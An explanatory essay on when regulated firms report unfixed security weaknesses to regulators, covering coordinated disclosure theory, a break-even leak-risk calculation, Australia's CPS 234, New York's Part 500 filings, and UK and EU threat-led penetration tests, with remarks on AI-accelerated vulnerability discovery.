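# Reporting Security Weaknesses to Regulators Before They Are Fixed

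## What a regulator is told before a weakness is fixed

Banks, power companies, makers of connected products and other regulated firms sometimes have to tell a government agency about a weakness in their computer security before they have fixed it. The agency can then press the firm to fix it. But the report creates a record of where the firm is exposed, and an attacker might steal that record or work out its contents from what the agency publishes. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar trade-off. An attacker who used such a record to copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, could run the model.

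In a hypothetical case, a bank exchanges payment files with its business customers through a server bought from a software vendor. A tester hired by the bank finds that the server's password-reset page does not verify who is making the request, so a stranger could take over an administrator's account. Nobody appears to have done so. The bank, which owns the server, knows first. The vendor needs to know because it maintains the code. The bank's supervisor (a regulator with continuing powers to examine a firm and demand repairs) may want to know. Other banks, some of which run the same product, may also want to know, and the public, which includes attackers as well as customers, may eventually want to know too.

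### Findings, incidents and the party that can repair

The tester has produced a security finding, which is a weakness that a test, audit, inspection or researcher has identified, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A security incident is an event in which an attacker or an accident compromised security, or may have done so. If the server's logs showed a stranger resetting the password last Tuesday, the bank would also have an incident. The distinction matters for secrecy because a report of an unexploited weakness may describe something that no attacker knows yet, whereas a report of a break-in usually describes something that at least one attacker already knows.

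Security researchers handle such discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party able to fix the flaw and tells the public later, usually once a fix exists. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) draws on nearly three decades of this work at the CERT Coordination Center. It reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? The finder usually tells the vendor first because the vendor is best placed to correct the flaw at its origin. The aim is to fix the flaw before attackers exploit it. A flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available is called a zero-day.

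*Balancing risk*, a statement from a group of technology companies called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, argues that no government agency can help to develop a patch, so reporting an unpatched flaw to one only increases the number of people who know about it. This argument is strong for a flaw in a vendor's code, but weaker for a bank's server that runs the code. Householder and colleagues distinguish a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, meaning one installed copy. They note that the vendor's patch is often only the first step, since every organisation that runs the product must still install it. A supervisor has considerable influence over how soon the bank installs a patch and whether the server stays online in the meantime.

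### Five levels of disclosure

Reports of flaws range in detail from a warning of a general problem in a named product to working attack code. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes a security community that generally prefers graded disclosure to publishing everything immediately. The scale below applies the same idea to reports that go to regulators, so that rules with widely different wording can be compared. No regulator or standards body uses this scale.

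| Level | What the report reveals | The bank's weakness at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attestation only | "We have a program for finding and repairing weaknesses, and it meets the rule." |
| 1 | Counts, severity and status | "One high-severity weakness, open." |
| 2 | Category and due date | "Weak access control, high severity, open. Repair due in 90 days." |
| 3 | Affected system and technical detail | "The password-reset page of our file-transfer server (product and version attached) does not verify the caller's identity. The server faces the internet." |
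| 4 | Steps to reproduce | The same, with the exact requests that the tester sent to take over the account. |

A vulnerability category, such as "weak access control", identifies the type of weakness but not the affected system or the method of attack. The remediation status shows whether the weakness is open, temporarily mitigated or repaired, and when a repair is due. If the bank let only its customers' network addresses reach the reset page, that would be a compensating measure, a temporary protection that lowers the risk until the weakness is repaired. The status would then change from open to temporarily mitigated.

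### Why a regulator asks

Some firms leave known weaknesses unfixed. The credit bureau Equifax had no standalone written policy on patching until 2015. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an audit after the policy was introduced found over 8,500 known vulnerabilities that the company had not patched, including more than 1,000 critical, high or medium risks on systems that outsiders could reach. The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach* reported that the backlog was at least 90 days old. Technology Decisions' *US Senate delivers scathing report on Equifax breach* reported that nobody carried out a further audit to check whether the company had caught up. In 2017 intruders got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a piece of web software, that Equifax had also failed to patch. The breach came about two years after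 the audit, so the case is evidence of a habit rather than a single oversight. A regulator with the list and its due dates could at least have asked every quarter how many items remained, though we can only guess whether Equifax would have moved faster.

A regulator can also compare reports from different firms. The legal scholar Peter Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, proposed that companies report their less serious data breaches to an agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission. The duty to report would make companies deal with the breaches, and the agency would accumulate data that no single company has. Swire was writing about incidents, but his reasoning applies fairly well to findings. If four banks report a faulty reset page in the same product, their supervisor can spot the common cause and warn a fifth. The supervisor needs level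 3 reports for that, with the system named, because four reports of "weak access control" would not reveal the connection.

Confidential reporting can reduce the pressure on a company to fix a weakness as well as increase it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, Swire criticised a bill in the US Congress that would have shielded security information from freedom-of-information requests once a company had shared it with the government, and would have exempted the company from liability for it. A company could then have used a filing to avoid publicity and lawsuits, which are two of its reasons to improve security. Swire added that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for security. If he was right, a confidential report is worth the risk only where the supervisor uses it to demand repairs.

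### Leak and inference

Roadmap risk is the chance that disclosed information helps an attacker find or choose a target. The information could leak. Householder and colleagues list deliberate and accidental leaks among the ordinary ways coordinated disclosure goes wrong, and intruders have broken into regulators' own systems. The Tech Accord also worries that governments that attack computer systems themselves might use a reported flaw to do so, and that a reporting rule in a country with careful agencies encourages countries without them to copy it.

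The other route is inference from published material, and there are real examples from the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, publishes weaknesses in federal agencies by category and status. In 2026 GAO listed as "Open" a recommendation that the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service verify that broad access to its payment systems matches what the responsible official approved. The bureau had implemented five of the 14 controls GAO examined in that audit. FedScoop reported that a separate annual GAO audit found 16 unresolved deficiencies and eight new ones at the bureau, in areas such as access controls and configuration management, and that the bureau withheld the details as sensitive. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags New IRS Security Gaps* reports that the US tax agency failed to repair certain flaws by its own deadlines, although attackers were known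 to be exploiting them.

A reader of these documents learns which agency has a problem, what kind it is, and that it persists, but not which server to try or how to get in. The published information might still be enough for a patient attacker deciding where to look. GAO evidently judges that public pressure on the agencies is worth that risk.

### When disclosure helps security

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) uses a two-by-two grid to classify disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Disclosure is better than secrecy when it helps defenders a lot and attackers little. Swire called this the Open Source paradigm, whose slogan is that there is no security through obscurity. Secrecy is better in the opposite case, the Military paradigm, whose slogan is that loose lips sink ships. He called the case in which both sides gain a lot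 Information Sharing, and the case in which neither gains much the Public Domain. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), his announcement of the article to a security mailing list, he called both slogans "often wrong".

How much secrecy helps depends largely on how often an attacker can try. Swire's 2001 draft gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it or sees it happen can tell the rest, and after that the pit is useless. Attackers can probe firewalls and mass-market software repeatedly with little effort and share what they learn just as easily, so keeping a system's design secret does little there. Anyone on the internet can try the bank's reset page, so secrecy gives the bank little more than time. That time can still be worth having. The network security experts Swire interviewed told him that knowledge of attacks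 often spread surprisingly slowly, because many attackers followed scripts they did not understand.

Swire concluded that disclosure tends to help attackers and not defenders where defenders can reliably identify one another and have a hierarchy that can put better defences in place. It helps defenders more where a system has many outside users and no one can warn only the friendly ones or order users to act. A supervised bank is closer to the first case. Its supervisor knows whom it is dealing with and can demand a repair, which favours a confidential report over a public notice until the weakness is fixed. Public notice becomes more useful once the vendor has a patch that thousands of other customers need to install.

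Putting values on the grid is difficult. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that nobody can easily estimate how much attackers learn, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire replied that the estimate is often hard. Another reply, *Security by Obscurity* from CITP, a Princeton research center, argued that what matters is the kind of secret one relies on. A cryptographic key is a good secret because its owner can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage if one leaks. By that standard an unfixed weakness is a poor secret, because the bank cannot change it overnight. This seems a reason to fix it sooner as well as to guard the file that describes it.

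*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites a related result by Shapiro and Siegel that the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and on how well the government can use openness to get weaknesses fixed. A simple calculation can include both factors.

### A break-even example

Every number in this example is an assumption. If an open flaw has a daily chance *p* of exploitation and stays open for *n* days, the chance that someone exploits it before repair is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bank repairs its server in 90 days on its own, or in 60 if the supervisor receives a report and presses the bank to fix it.

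| Case | Days open | Daily chance | Chance of exploitation before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 90 | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| Report, no leak | 60 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Detailed report, leaks at once | 60 | 2% | 70% |
| Category-only report, leaks at once | 60 | 0.2% | 11.3% |

A report that stays secret lowers the risk by 2.78 percentage points. A detailed report that leaks raises it by 64.42 points above its level without the leak. Reporting therefore lowers the risk overall only if the chance of a leak is below about 4.3% (2.78 ÷ 64.42). If intruders reached the supervisor's files about once every four years, the chance of a theft in any given 60 days would be roughly 4%, just below that limit.

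A thief would learn from the category-only report only that the bank has some weakness in access control. Assuming this no more than doubles the daily chance, and that the report gains the same 30 days as a full one, the threshold rises to about 51%. The report may well gain as much time, because a supervisor needs the due date more than the technical detail to press for repair. If it gains only ten days, the threshold drops to about 13%, compared with about 1.3% for a detailed report that gains ten days.

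The result also depends on what attackers already know. Suppose the daily chance of an attack is 1% from the start, perhaps because the flaw is easy to find, and a leak still raises it to 2%. The detailed report is then the better choice unless the chance of a leak exceeds about 57%, because speed matters more and a leak adds less to what attackers know. The most influential assumption is that a leak raises the daily chance from 0.1% to 2%. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, which supports the direction of that increase but not its size.

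The model treats every exploitation as equally harmful. It also assumes that the leak happens on the first day; a leak on day 30 would put the threshold for the detailed report at about 6.8%. It leaves out compensating measures. A bank that blocked the reset page on the afternoon of the test would gain much less from a faster repair, and a bank that noticed the leak could switch the server off. Finally, the model covers only one bank. A supervisor's files hold the weaknesses of many banks, so one theft could expose them all at once, while one good report could protect several banks that share a product.

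The model also leaves out changes in behaviour. A firm that must report every weakness it finds may search less thoroughly. The Tech Accord expects independent researchers to bring fewer flaws to vendors if governments hear of them before they are fixed. It proposes after-action reporting instead, in which the vendor explains how it handled the flaw after fixing it. That would remove the risk of leaking an unfixed weakness, but it would leave the bank in the example at or near 8.6%, because the supervisor would hear too late to speed up the repair.

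Finally, the daily chance is unlikely to stay constant. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) starts from the observation that AI is useful to both sides, since a firm can use a model to check its own code and an intruder can use the same model to look for a way in. Swire's unskilled attacker of 2001 gave up when one step of the script failed. With such a model, he may need much less than a full report to get in, and he may find the reset page without any report.

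## Australia and New York: reporting weaknesses that will stay open

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the country's banks, insurers and most of its pension (superannuation) funds. Since July 2019 it has required them to report some weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. Paragraph 36 of APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) requires a firm to notify APRA within 10 business days of becoming aware of a material weakness in a security control, if it expects it cannot fix the weakness "in a timely manner". Paragraph 35 gives a firm at most 72 hours after becoming aware of an incident to report it, if the incident had, or could have had, a material effect on the firm or its customers, or if the firm has reported it to another regulator.

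APRA explained its reasons in *Information security* (2018), its response to comments on a draft of the standard. It said that a weakness a firm cannot fix soon may be a sign of wider problems with the firm's security. Its example was a round of tests showing that several key controls were ineffective or missing. APRA therefore seems to want these reports more for what they reveal about the firm than for the individual flaw.

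APRA's draft gave firms five business days to report a weakness and 24 hours to report an incident. APRA received 39 submissions. Firms generally found the deadlines onerous, and some predicted that APRA would be inundated with reports because the draft did not define what was serious enough to report. APRA lengthened both deadlines but did not add a definition.

### From a test result to the regulator

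Suppose the bank with the faulty password-reset page is Australian. Its tester, who must be independent of the people who run the server, reports the flaw. The vendor expects to have a patch in 90 days. The bank's security team must decide whether 90 days is timely. If it is not, paragraph 29 requires the bank to escalate the result to its board or senior management. Some firms had asked APRA to limit this duty to material deficiencies, but the final text covers "any testing results" that reveal a deficiency the firm cannot fix in time.

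The bank then has to decide whether the weakness is material. A page that could let a stranger into customers' payment files almost certainly is, so the bank must notify APRA by the Monday two weeks later, even if it has not settled on a response. In its guide to the standard, *CPG 234 Information Security* (2019), APRA says it expects notice as soon as possible, even if the firm has incomplete information.

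If the server's logs showed that a stranger had already reset the password, the bank would have 72 hours instead. The standard defines an incident as an "actual or potential compromise". Under the guide, a compromise is "potential" when something has happened, such as an alert or a customer complaint, and the firm must investigate whether it amounts to a compromise. An open weakness alone does not meet that definition, so a weakness found in a test, with no sign of misuse in the logs, falls under paragraph 36.

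The start of the 10 days is less clear if the bank first expects a timely fix and later does not. Suppose the vendor promises a patch in three weeks, which the bank considers timely, and then postpones it to day 90. The natural reading is that the period starts when the bank learns of the delay. The page will have been open for up to three weeks by then.

### What "material" and "timely" leave to the firm

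The standard defines neither word. In a later letter to firms, *Additional insights on common cyber resilience weaknesses*, APRA treats a gap as notifiable under paragraph 36 if it "could materially impact the entity's risk profile or financial soundness". iTnews' *APRA “has observed weakness” in data loss protection* quotes the same test from a letter about backups. The test is partly circular, but it directs attention to the consequences for the whole firm. A flaw in a minor system can still qualify because, as APRA pointed out in 2018, an attacker can reach a more important asset through one that looks immaterial.

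"Timely" is even vaguer, because the guide repeatedly calls for timely repair without giving a number of days. A bank whose policy allows 30 days for severe flaws and one whose policy allows 120 could, in good faith, disagree about whether a patch that takes 90 days is timely. Paragraph 36 also leaves open whether a compensating measure, such as blocking outsiders from the reset page, counts as remediation.

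The guide is more useful on how firms learn of material weaknesses. Besides a firm's own tests and audits, APRA lists incidents at the firm or elsewhere, and notices from vendors and service providers. APRA expects a firm to escalate a material weakness internally and draw up a remediation strategy. The guide creates no requirements of its own, so none of this is enforceable.

Firms had also asked what a notice must contain. APRA's 2018 reply set a minimum only for incident notices, which had to state the nature of the incident and which other regulators knew of it. The guide's section on notifications links to separate online forms for incidents and control weaknesses but does not list the fields of either. According to APRA's *Notify a breach*, weakness notices remained separate when APRA moved its breach reports to a new system in May 2026. APRA does not treat a weakness notice as a report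 that the firm has broken a rule.

The wording of paragraph 36 guarantees only level 1 disclosure, in which the notice reveals that the firm has at least one material weakness and expects it to stay open. A firm that adds the type of weakness and its repair plan reaches level 2. The standard does not require the notice to include the affected system or the method of attack, although a supervisor can ask for more after receiving it.

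### What APRA's assessments found

APRA has required firms to appoint independent auditors to assess their compliance with CPS 234. Farthing and Green, in *CPS 234 Tripartite Review*, count nine audits in a 2021 pilot and report that the work in 2022 focused on medium-sized and larger deposit-takers. In response to a freedom-of-information request, APRA (2023) said it had received 55 reports from banks and other deposit-takers, nine from superannuation funds and 12 from insurers. It had no figure for the share of firms that complied.

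APRA published the main results in July 2023 in *Cyber security stocktake exposes gaps* (2023). They covered the first round of assessments, which included about 24% of the firms APRA regulates. The program was meant to reach more than 300 firms by the end of that year. Late or inconsistent reporting of material incidents and control weaknesses was one of the six most common gaps. Some firms had left APRA's notification requirements out of their policies. Others had no clear criteria for what to report, or had contracts that did not require critical suppliers to tell them about weaknesses. Some had no process for identifying reportable matters.

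These findings concern procedures. The reporting gap was common, but APRA gave no percentage for it and did not estimate how many weaknesses had gone unreported. The first round also leaned towards larger deposit-takers, so its results may not match the rest of the industry. The findings still suggest a problem with APRA's decision to leave the definition of materiality to firms, because many had no criteria five years after firms had asked APRA to supply some.

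### Publishing weaknesses without names

APRA publishes lists of common weaknesses without naming the firms that have them. In one letter, it reports that some systems deviate from their approved secure settings, that firms lack complete inventories of privileged accounts (those with administrator-level powers), and that testers often examine the same few systems repeatedly. An attacker reading the letter learns that Australian financial firms sometimes protect administrator accounts poorly, but he would probably have tried those accounts anyway. Unlike GAO's audits of named US agencies, the letter does not help him choose a target.

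The letters also lead to new reports, because APRA expects every firm to compare its own controls with the list, and a firm must report any material gap it finds. One firm's weakness can therefore lead another to find and report the same problem, without either learning the other's name. APRA uses incident reports in the same way. Regulation Tomorrow's *A time tested approach for a new world of technological risks* (2025) summarises an APRA speech on recurring patterns in recent notifications, including weak authentication and failures at service providers that spread to the firms they served. This is close to the pooling of reports that Swire proposed in 2006.

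In 2025 APRA went further with superannuation funds after credential stuffing incidents, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services. InvestorDaily's *APRA ramps up pressure on super funds over cyber weaknesses* reports that every fund had to assess its own controls by 31 August. A fund that found weaknesses had to report them to APRA or justify to APRA why they were not material.

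### Faster discovery in 2026

APRA's statements in 2026 made the meaning of "timely" more important. In an April letter to industry that mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, APRA (2026) observed that firms were using AI to find vulnerabilities but struggling to fix them as quickly, and that their patching schedules did not consistently keep up with the faster threat. The letter drew on APRA's work with a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025.

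APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets and financial services, then held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations in June and July. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) suggests that boards ask whether their firms can repair critical vulnerabilities "quickly enough" and look for evidence of repair within "acceptable timeframes", but it gives no number for either. In a joint media release from APRA (2026), ASIC commissioner Simone Constant warned that attackers were using frontier models to find and exploit vulnerabilities that might previously have taken a professional team months to find.

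If she is right, a repair time that seemed reasonable in 2019 may no longer be timely, and paragraph 36 should lead to more notices even if its text stays the same. The reporting deadline of ten business days, usually 14 calendar days, would also look long. The chance of an attack in that time is about 1.4% if the daily chance of exploitation is 0.1%, as assumed in the earlier example, but about 25% if the daily chance is 2%.

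### New York's annual filing

The New York State Department of Financial Services collects reports of weaknesses through a yearly compliance filing. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, covers financial firms and insurance agencies. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that amendments effective in November 2023 introduced a choice between two filings, first due in April 2024. A firm certifies that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year, or it acknowledges that it did not. Both options are in section 500.17(b), according to Orrick's *NYDFS reminds covered entities to submit notifications by April 15* (2025).

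An acknowledgement must identify every section with which the firm did not materially comply. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written by a trade association for its member insurance agencies, explains that the firm must also describe the failure and its extent, and either confirm that it has since met the requirements or give a timeline for meeting them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign whichever form the firm submits, and the firm must keep the supporting documents for five years. Big I New York notes that a certification must be based on enough data and documentation to demonstrate material compliance.

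The New York filing covers failures to comply with the regulation, and one weak page is not necessarily such a failure. If the bank fixed its reset page and otherwise complied, it could probably certify compliance without mentioning the page. But a bank that lacked adequate access controls across many systems would have to acknowledge that in its filing.

| Filing | What triggers it | Deadline | Disclosure level |
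|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, paragraph 36 notice | A material control weakness that the firm expects not to fix in a timely manner | 10 business days | 1 from the wording; 2 with the type of weakness and a repair plan |
| New York certification | Material compliance in the previous calendar year | 15 April | 0 |
| New York acknowledgement | Material noncompliance with one or more sections | 15 April | About 2; 3 if the description names systems |

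How much the acknowledgement reveals depends on how fully the firm describes the "nature and extent" of its failure. The section number roughly indicates the type of vulnerability, and the timeline roughly indicates when the firm expects to fix it. If the firm also names the servers that lack adequate protection, the acknowledgement is considerably more useful to a thief.

### Optimistic repair dates

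Paragraph 36 gives firms a reason to be optimistic about repair dates. If the bank expects to fix its reset page in three weeks and considers that timely, it need not tell APRA. If it expects the repair to take too long to be timely, it must report the weakness, and APRA intensifies its oversight where assessments identify gaps and firms report breaches. Mallesons' *APRA finds gaps in compliance with CPS 234* (2023) reports that APRA raised the health insurer Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million after a cyber incident, until the company completed an agreed program of repairs. APRA was responding to an incident rather than a reported weakness, but the case shows how much pressure it can apply once it is involved.

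The same estimate can keep the weakness from the board, because paragraph 29 also applies only where the firm cannot make a timely repair. An optimistic repair date could therefore let a security team avoid scrutiny by both the board and the regulator.

That advantage should not last. Once the three weeks have passed and the page is still open, the bank can hardly still claim to expect a timely repair. Under the guide, firms should formally track follow-up work from tests, which leaves dated records that an auditor or supervisor can check. After its pilot assessments and other supervisory work, APRA concluded that boards should do more to challenge what management tells them about cyber resilience. But these checks work only if someone carries them out, and the 2023 findings contain no count of missed repair dates. The findings suggest that many firms failed to report simply because they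 had no working procedure for it.

The trigger also keeps APRA's files smaller. Suppose a bank finds 40 material weaknesses in a year and fixes 36 of them promptly. It reports only the other four to APRA, so a thief who broke into APRA's files would find four entries instead of 40. But those four would stay open longest, so they would be the most likely to still be usable when he reads about them.

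A fixed time limit would remove most of a firm's incentive to predict a quick fix. APRA could require notice of any material weakness still open after 30 days, regardless of when the firm expects to fix it, and would then receive somewhat more reports. A supervisor that orders attack tests itself, as British and euro-area supervisors do, depends less on the firm's forecast.

New York's rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers the previous year. A firm that materially failed to comply in 2025 cannot avoid acknowledging it by promising a repair in May 2026. The firm still chooses its own timeline, but the next April's filing gives the regulator a chance to check whether the firm kept to it. The drawback of reporting on the previous year is delay. A failure that began on 1 January 2025 might not reach the regulator until 15 April 2026, more than 15 months later. A report that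 late could not shorten a 90-day repair, though it might have helped with a long-standing backlog like Equifax's.

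## Attack tests on British and euro-area banks

British and euro-area supervisors can have a bank attacked without waiting for it to decide that a weakness is material or will be slow to repair. In a threat-led penetration test, the bank hires outside testers to work out how real attackers would target it and try those methods on its live systems, while the supervisor follows the work. This gives the supervisor evidence that does not depend on the bank's own forecast. But the testers' report also describes how they got in, so it is far more useful to a thief than an Australian weakness notice.

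The Bank of England has run such tests since 2014 under the name CBEST, together with its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets. According to the Bank's 2024 guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators can select a firm as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for a test.

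### Inside a CBEST test

Suppose the bank with the faulty password-reset page is British and the regulators select it for a test. It has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. It then forms a control group of a few senior people, who run the test and are the only staff who know about it. The bank needs the regulators' approval to add or remove a member, and must tell them immediately if it suspects the test is no longer secret. Everyone else, including the staff who watch the network for intruders, should believe the attack is real, because the test also measures whether they notice it.

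The regulator chooses the business services to test, such as customer payments, and the control group proposes the systems behind them. One accredited company gathers intelligence on who might attack the bank, how they operate and what an outsider can find out about the bank, including information it has leaked by accident. A second accredited company uses this intelligence to plan and carry out the attack. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about 10 weeks for intelligence and 14 for the attack, and puts the whole exercise at an average of 9 to 12 months. Real attackers may take longer to prepare, so if the testers get stuck, the bank can help them past the obstacle and let them try the next stage.

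The intelligence company would probably find the weakness in the reset page early, since the page faces the internet. The company must tell the control group at once about any major vulnerability it finds, and the bank is free to fix it. A quick repair does not spoil the test, because the testers can later act as if the weakness were still there. The bank should still tell the regulator about the weakness after fixing it, which the Australian rule would not require.

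A weakness found during the attack may stay unfixed for longer, because an urgent repair could alert the defenders to the test. The regulator hears about progress in meetings, usually weekly, and normally receives a draft report within two weeks of the end of the attack.

### What the regulator holds

The regulator does not normally receive the testers' own evidence, which would probably let a reader repeat the attack (level 4 on the disclosure scale). Before sharing the report, the bank must remove personal information and technical details such as server names, network addresses and command lines. The regulator still gets a detailed description of the findings and of how far the testers got through each stage of each scenario. All documents use a code name for the bank.

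The guide is not entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere it asks the bank to share documents "unredacted (unless otherwise required)", and the regulators' standard contract clauses warn against unnecessary redaction. The same clauses require the bank to hand over any draft or final document, with supporting information, if the regulator asks. Together, these provisions probably mean that the regulator keeps a version without the technical detail and can demand the rest when it needs it.

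A thief who stole one redacted report might learn that the testers got in through a supplier's account, found passwords on a shared drive and used them to reach the payment system, but he would not know which drive or which bank. The regulator also holds other documents from the same test. The scope specification lists the key systems behind each service, and the targeting report describes the bank's people, processes and infrastructure as an attacker would see them. The bank has to strip technical details from these too, but a thief who took all the documents could compare them, and the description of the services might be enough to identify the bank.

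The testing companies are another possible source of leaks, since they hold evidence that the regulator does not. Their contracts must set minimum standards of security and confidentiality, but the register of accredited companies is public, so an attacker can see whom to target. The regulators encourage banks to change testers between tests, which brings in new methods and avoids dependence on one company. But it also spreads a bank's old findings across more companies, unless the contracts require them to delete the evidence.

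In return for these risks, the regulator gets results that the bank has less influence over. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has excluded vulnerable systems from the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a more favourable report. The testers also assess how well the bank detects and responds to attacks, and the bank cannot vet that assessment before the regulator sees it.

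### Repair plans and due dates

CBEST has no pass mark. The bank drafts a remediation plan, the regulator comments on it, and the two agree on a final version. Supervisors then track the repairs, which can take six to 12 months or longer, and the bank must formally confirm when it has completed each one.

STAR-FS, a sister scheme that the regulators introduced in 2024 for a wider range of firms, has a public template for such plans. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Remediation Plan Template* (2024) gives an example of a weakness in ADCS, the Microsoft service that issues digital certificates inside a company's network. A badly configured certificate template allowed an ordinary user to steal credentials and gain greater privileges, which the testers rate as critical. The firm has removed the faulty certificate template and now rates the risk as high, with a target of low. It still has to find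 every similar service in the group, write a rule to detect misuse and redesign how it approves certificates. The plan's overall status is "In progress", and it has spaces for due dates and the names of the responsible executives.

This falls between level 2 and level 3, because it names the technology and the type of misuse but no particular server. It also addresses two problems in the Australian rule. The plan separates immediate measures from the full repair, so the supervisor can see which the firm has finished. The firm must also agree any change to actions, timelines or owners with the regulator, so it cannot quietly move a date. If it decides to accept a risk, it must record that decision and plan to review it. The firm therefore gains much less from an optimistic forecast than it would in Australia.

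The drawback is that a plan that takes a year to complete stays useful to a thief throughout that year. With the assumed numbers from the earlier example, a weakness with a 0.1% daily chance of being exploited has a 16.5% chance over 180 days. If a thief read the plan on the first day and the daily chance doubled, the 180-day chance would rise to 30.3%. Banks should contain their worst findings much sooner than that, as the firm in the template did, so these figures apply better to the slower repairs.

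### The EU's tests and their attestation

Euro-area banks face similar tests. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks created TIBER-EU, a common framework for these tests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation from 2022, makes threat-led tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select.

At the end of a test, the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a remediation plan. Springlex's *Annex 7*, an unofficial copy of part of the detailed EU rules, lists the contents of a closing report. The report covers the attack paths the testers used, the targets they did and did not reach, and any times the bank's defenders detected them. It also covers the vulnerabilities and how critical they are, the root causes of successful attacks, and a high-level remediation plan.

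The attack paths are probably the most sensitive item, because they show an attacker which weaknesses to combine and in what order. Knowing only that a bank has "weak access control" would leave him most of the work. A path would help him more if the bank names the systems along it than if it describes the path in general terms.

The authority then issues an attestation, which confirms that the test met the EU's requirements. Authorities in other countries can accept it instead of ordering their own test. The attestation is level 0 disclosure. It covers only how the bank carried out the test, so a bank whose testers reached every target could still receive one. An authority that wants to know which weaknesses have not been fixed also needs the summary and the plan.

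The British guide also allows joint tests, in which regulators from several countries take part and receive reports as required. Each regulator can then press for repairs, but there are more copies of the reports that could leak. In the earlier example, the highest acceptable chance of a leak was about 4.3% for a detailed report. If two regulators each had an independent 4% chance of losing the file, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 7.8%. The second regulator would have to speed up the repair considerably to justify giving it a copy.

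| Document | Main contents | Who receives it | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' full evidence | Systems, commands, configuration | The bank's control group; the regulator on request | 4 |
| CBEST report for the regulator | Findings and progress through each scenario, without technical identifiers | UK regulators | Between 2 and 3 |
| Remediation plan | Severity, status, owners, due dates | The regulator or authority | 2, with some of 3 |
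| EU closing report | Attack paths, vulnerabilities, root causes, outline of repairs | The bank's authority | About 3 |
| EU attestation | Confirmation that the test met the rules | Other authorities | 0 |
| CBEST thematic report | Categories of weakness across all tested firms | The public | Category only, no firm named |

### What an attacker could learn from the yearly reports

The regulators combine the findings of each CBEST cycle into a thematic report that names no firms. Linklaters' *Cyber focus* (2023) notes that only participating firms saw the results before 2023. That year's report was the first the regulators published in full, according to the FCA's *Cyber resilience good practice for firms*. The regulators explained in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) that they wanted the whole UK financial sector to benefit from the lessons.

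The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), which came out in January 2026, covers 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure firms. It groups the weaknesses that testers exploited into five areas:

- **Infrastructure and data security:** unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, and poor encryption of stored data.
- **Identity and access:** weak passwords, passwords stored in readable form, and accounts with more powers than they need.
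- **Detection and response:** badly tuned alerts and too little inspection of network traffic.
- **Network security:** too few barriers between critical systems, or between development and live systems.
- **Staff culture and training:** employees who fell for phishing or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did not properly check who was calling.

For the first time, the regulators also matched the testers' techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. These seem to be steps in the attacks rather than separate weaknesses.

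An attacker learns from this that some well-known methods still worked against large British financial firms in 2025, which could help him decide what to try first, perhaps a call to the helpdesk. But he cannot estimate his chances, because the report does not give the number of firms, out of 13, that had each weakness. It also gives no firm's name, systems or repair dates. Criminals already know much of the rest. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on the subject, describes in the same report how a criminal group called Scattered Spider has persuaded helpdesks to reset passwords.

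The categories have also changed little. Radmore (2023), in *Regulators publish 2023 cyber findings*, lists six areas, and the 2025 edition has essentially the same ones, with secure configuration and data security combined. In the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), the regulators wrote that their findings "again" highlighted basic security practices. An attacker who read that edition would have learned little more from the latest one. The tests may still have achieved something, since the regulators test different firms over time and categories this broad could hide a lot of improvement.

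Defenders probably gain more, because a firm that has never had a CBEST test can check its helpdesk and shared drives for the same problems. But the British report creates no new regulatory expectations, so the benefit depends on the firm choosing to check. APRA's letters on common weaknesses have more force, because they can lead to new reports.

### The European Central Bank's July letter

In 2026 the ECB asked its banks to report on a larger scale. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, had warned in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). He meant access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which euro-area banks could not use at the time. Large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged.

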